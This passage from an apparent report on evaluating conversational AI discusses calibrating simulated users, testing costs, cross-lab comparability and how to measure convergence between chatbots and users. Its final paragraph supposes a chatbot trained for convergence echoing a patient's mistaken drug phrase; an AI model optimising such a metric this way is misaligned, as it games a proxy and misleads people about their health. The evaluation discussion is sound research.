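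For now, evaluators should calibrate simulated users against real people. They can do this by running part of the test with real people and publishing how the results differ. They can also use several simulators and report the results for each separately, as Seshadri and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both recommend. If two models rank in the same order with every simulator and with the real people, evaluators can reasonably rely on simulation for the rest of the comparison.

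### Cost and comparability

Testing every combination gets expensive quickly. Five models, four scaffolds and six kinds of user make 120 combinations, or 6,000 conversations at 50 each. But an evaluator doesn't need to test them all. Kempermann and colleagues suggest starting with highly vulnerable users in situations where bad advice could do serious harm. If a small test that crosses model, scaffold and user shows little interaction between them, the evaluator can combine groups to save money. Tests with real people are also feasible on a useful scale. Seshadri and colleagues recruited roughly 340 people, each of whom completed four tasks in about 40 minutes.

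Comparability is a harder problem, because if every laboratory uses its own scaffold and users, nobody can tell whether a better score means a better model. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that laboratories test their models with the same fixed set of scaffolds. They also want researchers to state which model, scaffold, users and setting their evidence covers, and to write "not measured" where they have no evidence. Researchers would then report how a model scored on certain dimensions under certain conditions, rather than claim that it "is aligned".

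A shared scaffold can still favour one model, as the instruction to help with checking favoured Claude. Laboratories could report one result with the shared scaffold, to allow a comparison under the same conditions, and another with the scaffold the developer considers best, which would be closer to what customers get.

Companies that already monitor their products in use usually measure things like how often people come back or finish a task. These measures show whether a product meets the company's goals, but people may keep returning to a companion app that is bad for them.

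### How to use convergence

Convergence is much easier to measure than welfare because evaluators need only transcripts. That makes it an attractive measure, but they need to take several precautions.

Evaluators should report the model's alignment with the user separately from the user's alignment with the model, for opinions as well as for words. Averaging the two English noun scores in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* would give .29, which would suggest that ChatGPT and its users were copying each other unusually closely, when only ChatGPT was.

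A score also needs two baselines, one from pairs of people doing the same task and one from shuffled partners, like the re-paired players in the tangram games. *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2024) used shuffled partners to study 66 conversations in which people described unfamiliar objects to each other. Real partners shared more expressions than shuffled ones, so the objects alone couldn't explain the overlap.

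Shuffling has to preserve as much of the task as possible, but even careful matching is imperfect. In the tangram games that Wang and colleagues analysed, the shuffled human pairs took 15% more turns per round than the real ones, while the shuffled GPT-5 pairs took about 15% fewer.

Evaluators should also control for length, which explained much of the apparent style matching that Gao and colleagues examined.

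Even with these controls, the evaluator needs a measure of accuracy or welfare, because a high score can accompany worsening performance, and partners who understand each other better may use fewer shared expressions. Wang and colleagues' GPT-5 agents shared wording in nearly every turn, yet they failed more often as a session went on, with the odds of failure roughly tripling for each standard deviation increase in round number. In the face-to-face conversations, people dropped some of their shared expressions as they built up common ground.

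A high convergence score is a poor target. Blevins and colleagues found that larger models and tuned models generally converged less, so a ranking by convergence would tend to put the less capable models first. Training a chatbot to score higher could also make it worse at repairing misunderstandings. If Ben types "blood pressure tablets" when he means blood thinners, a chatbot rewarded for using his words would repeat the phrase when it should ask whether he means blood thinners.
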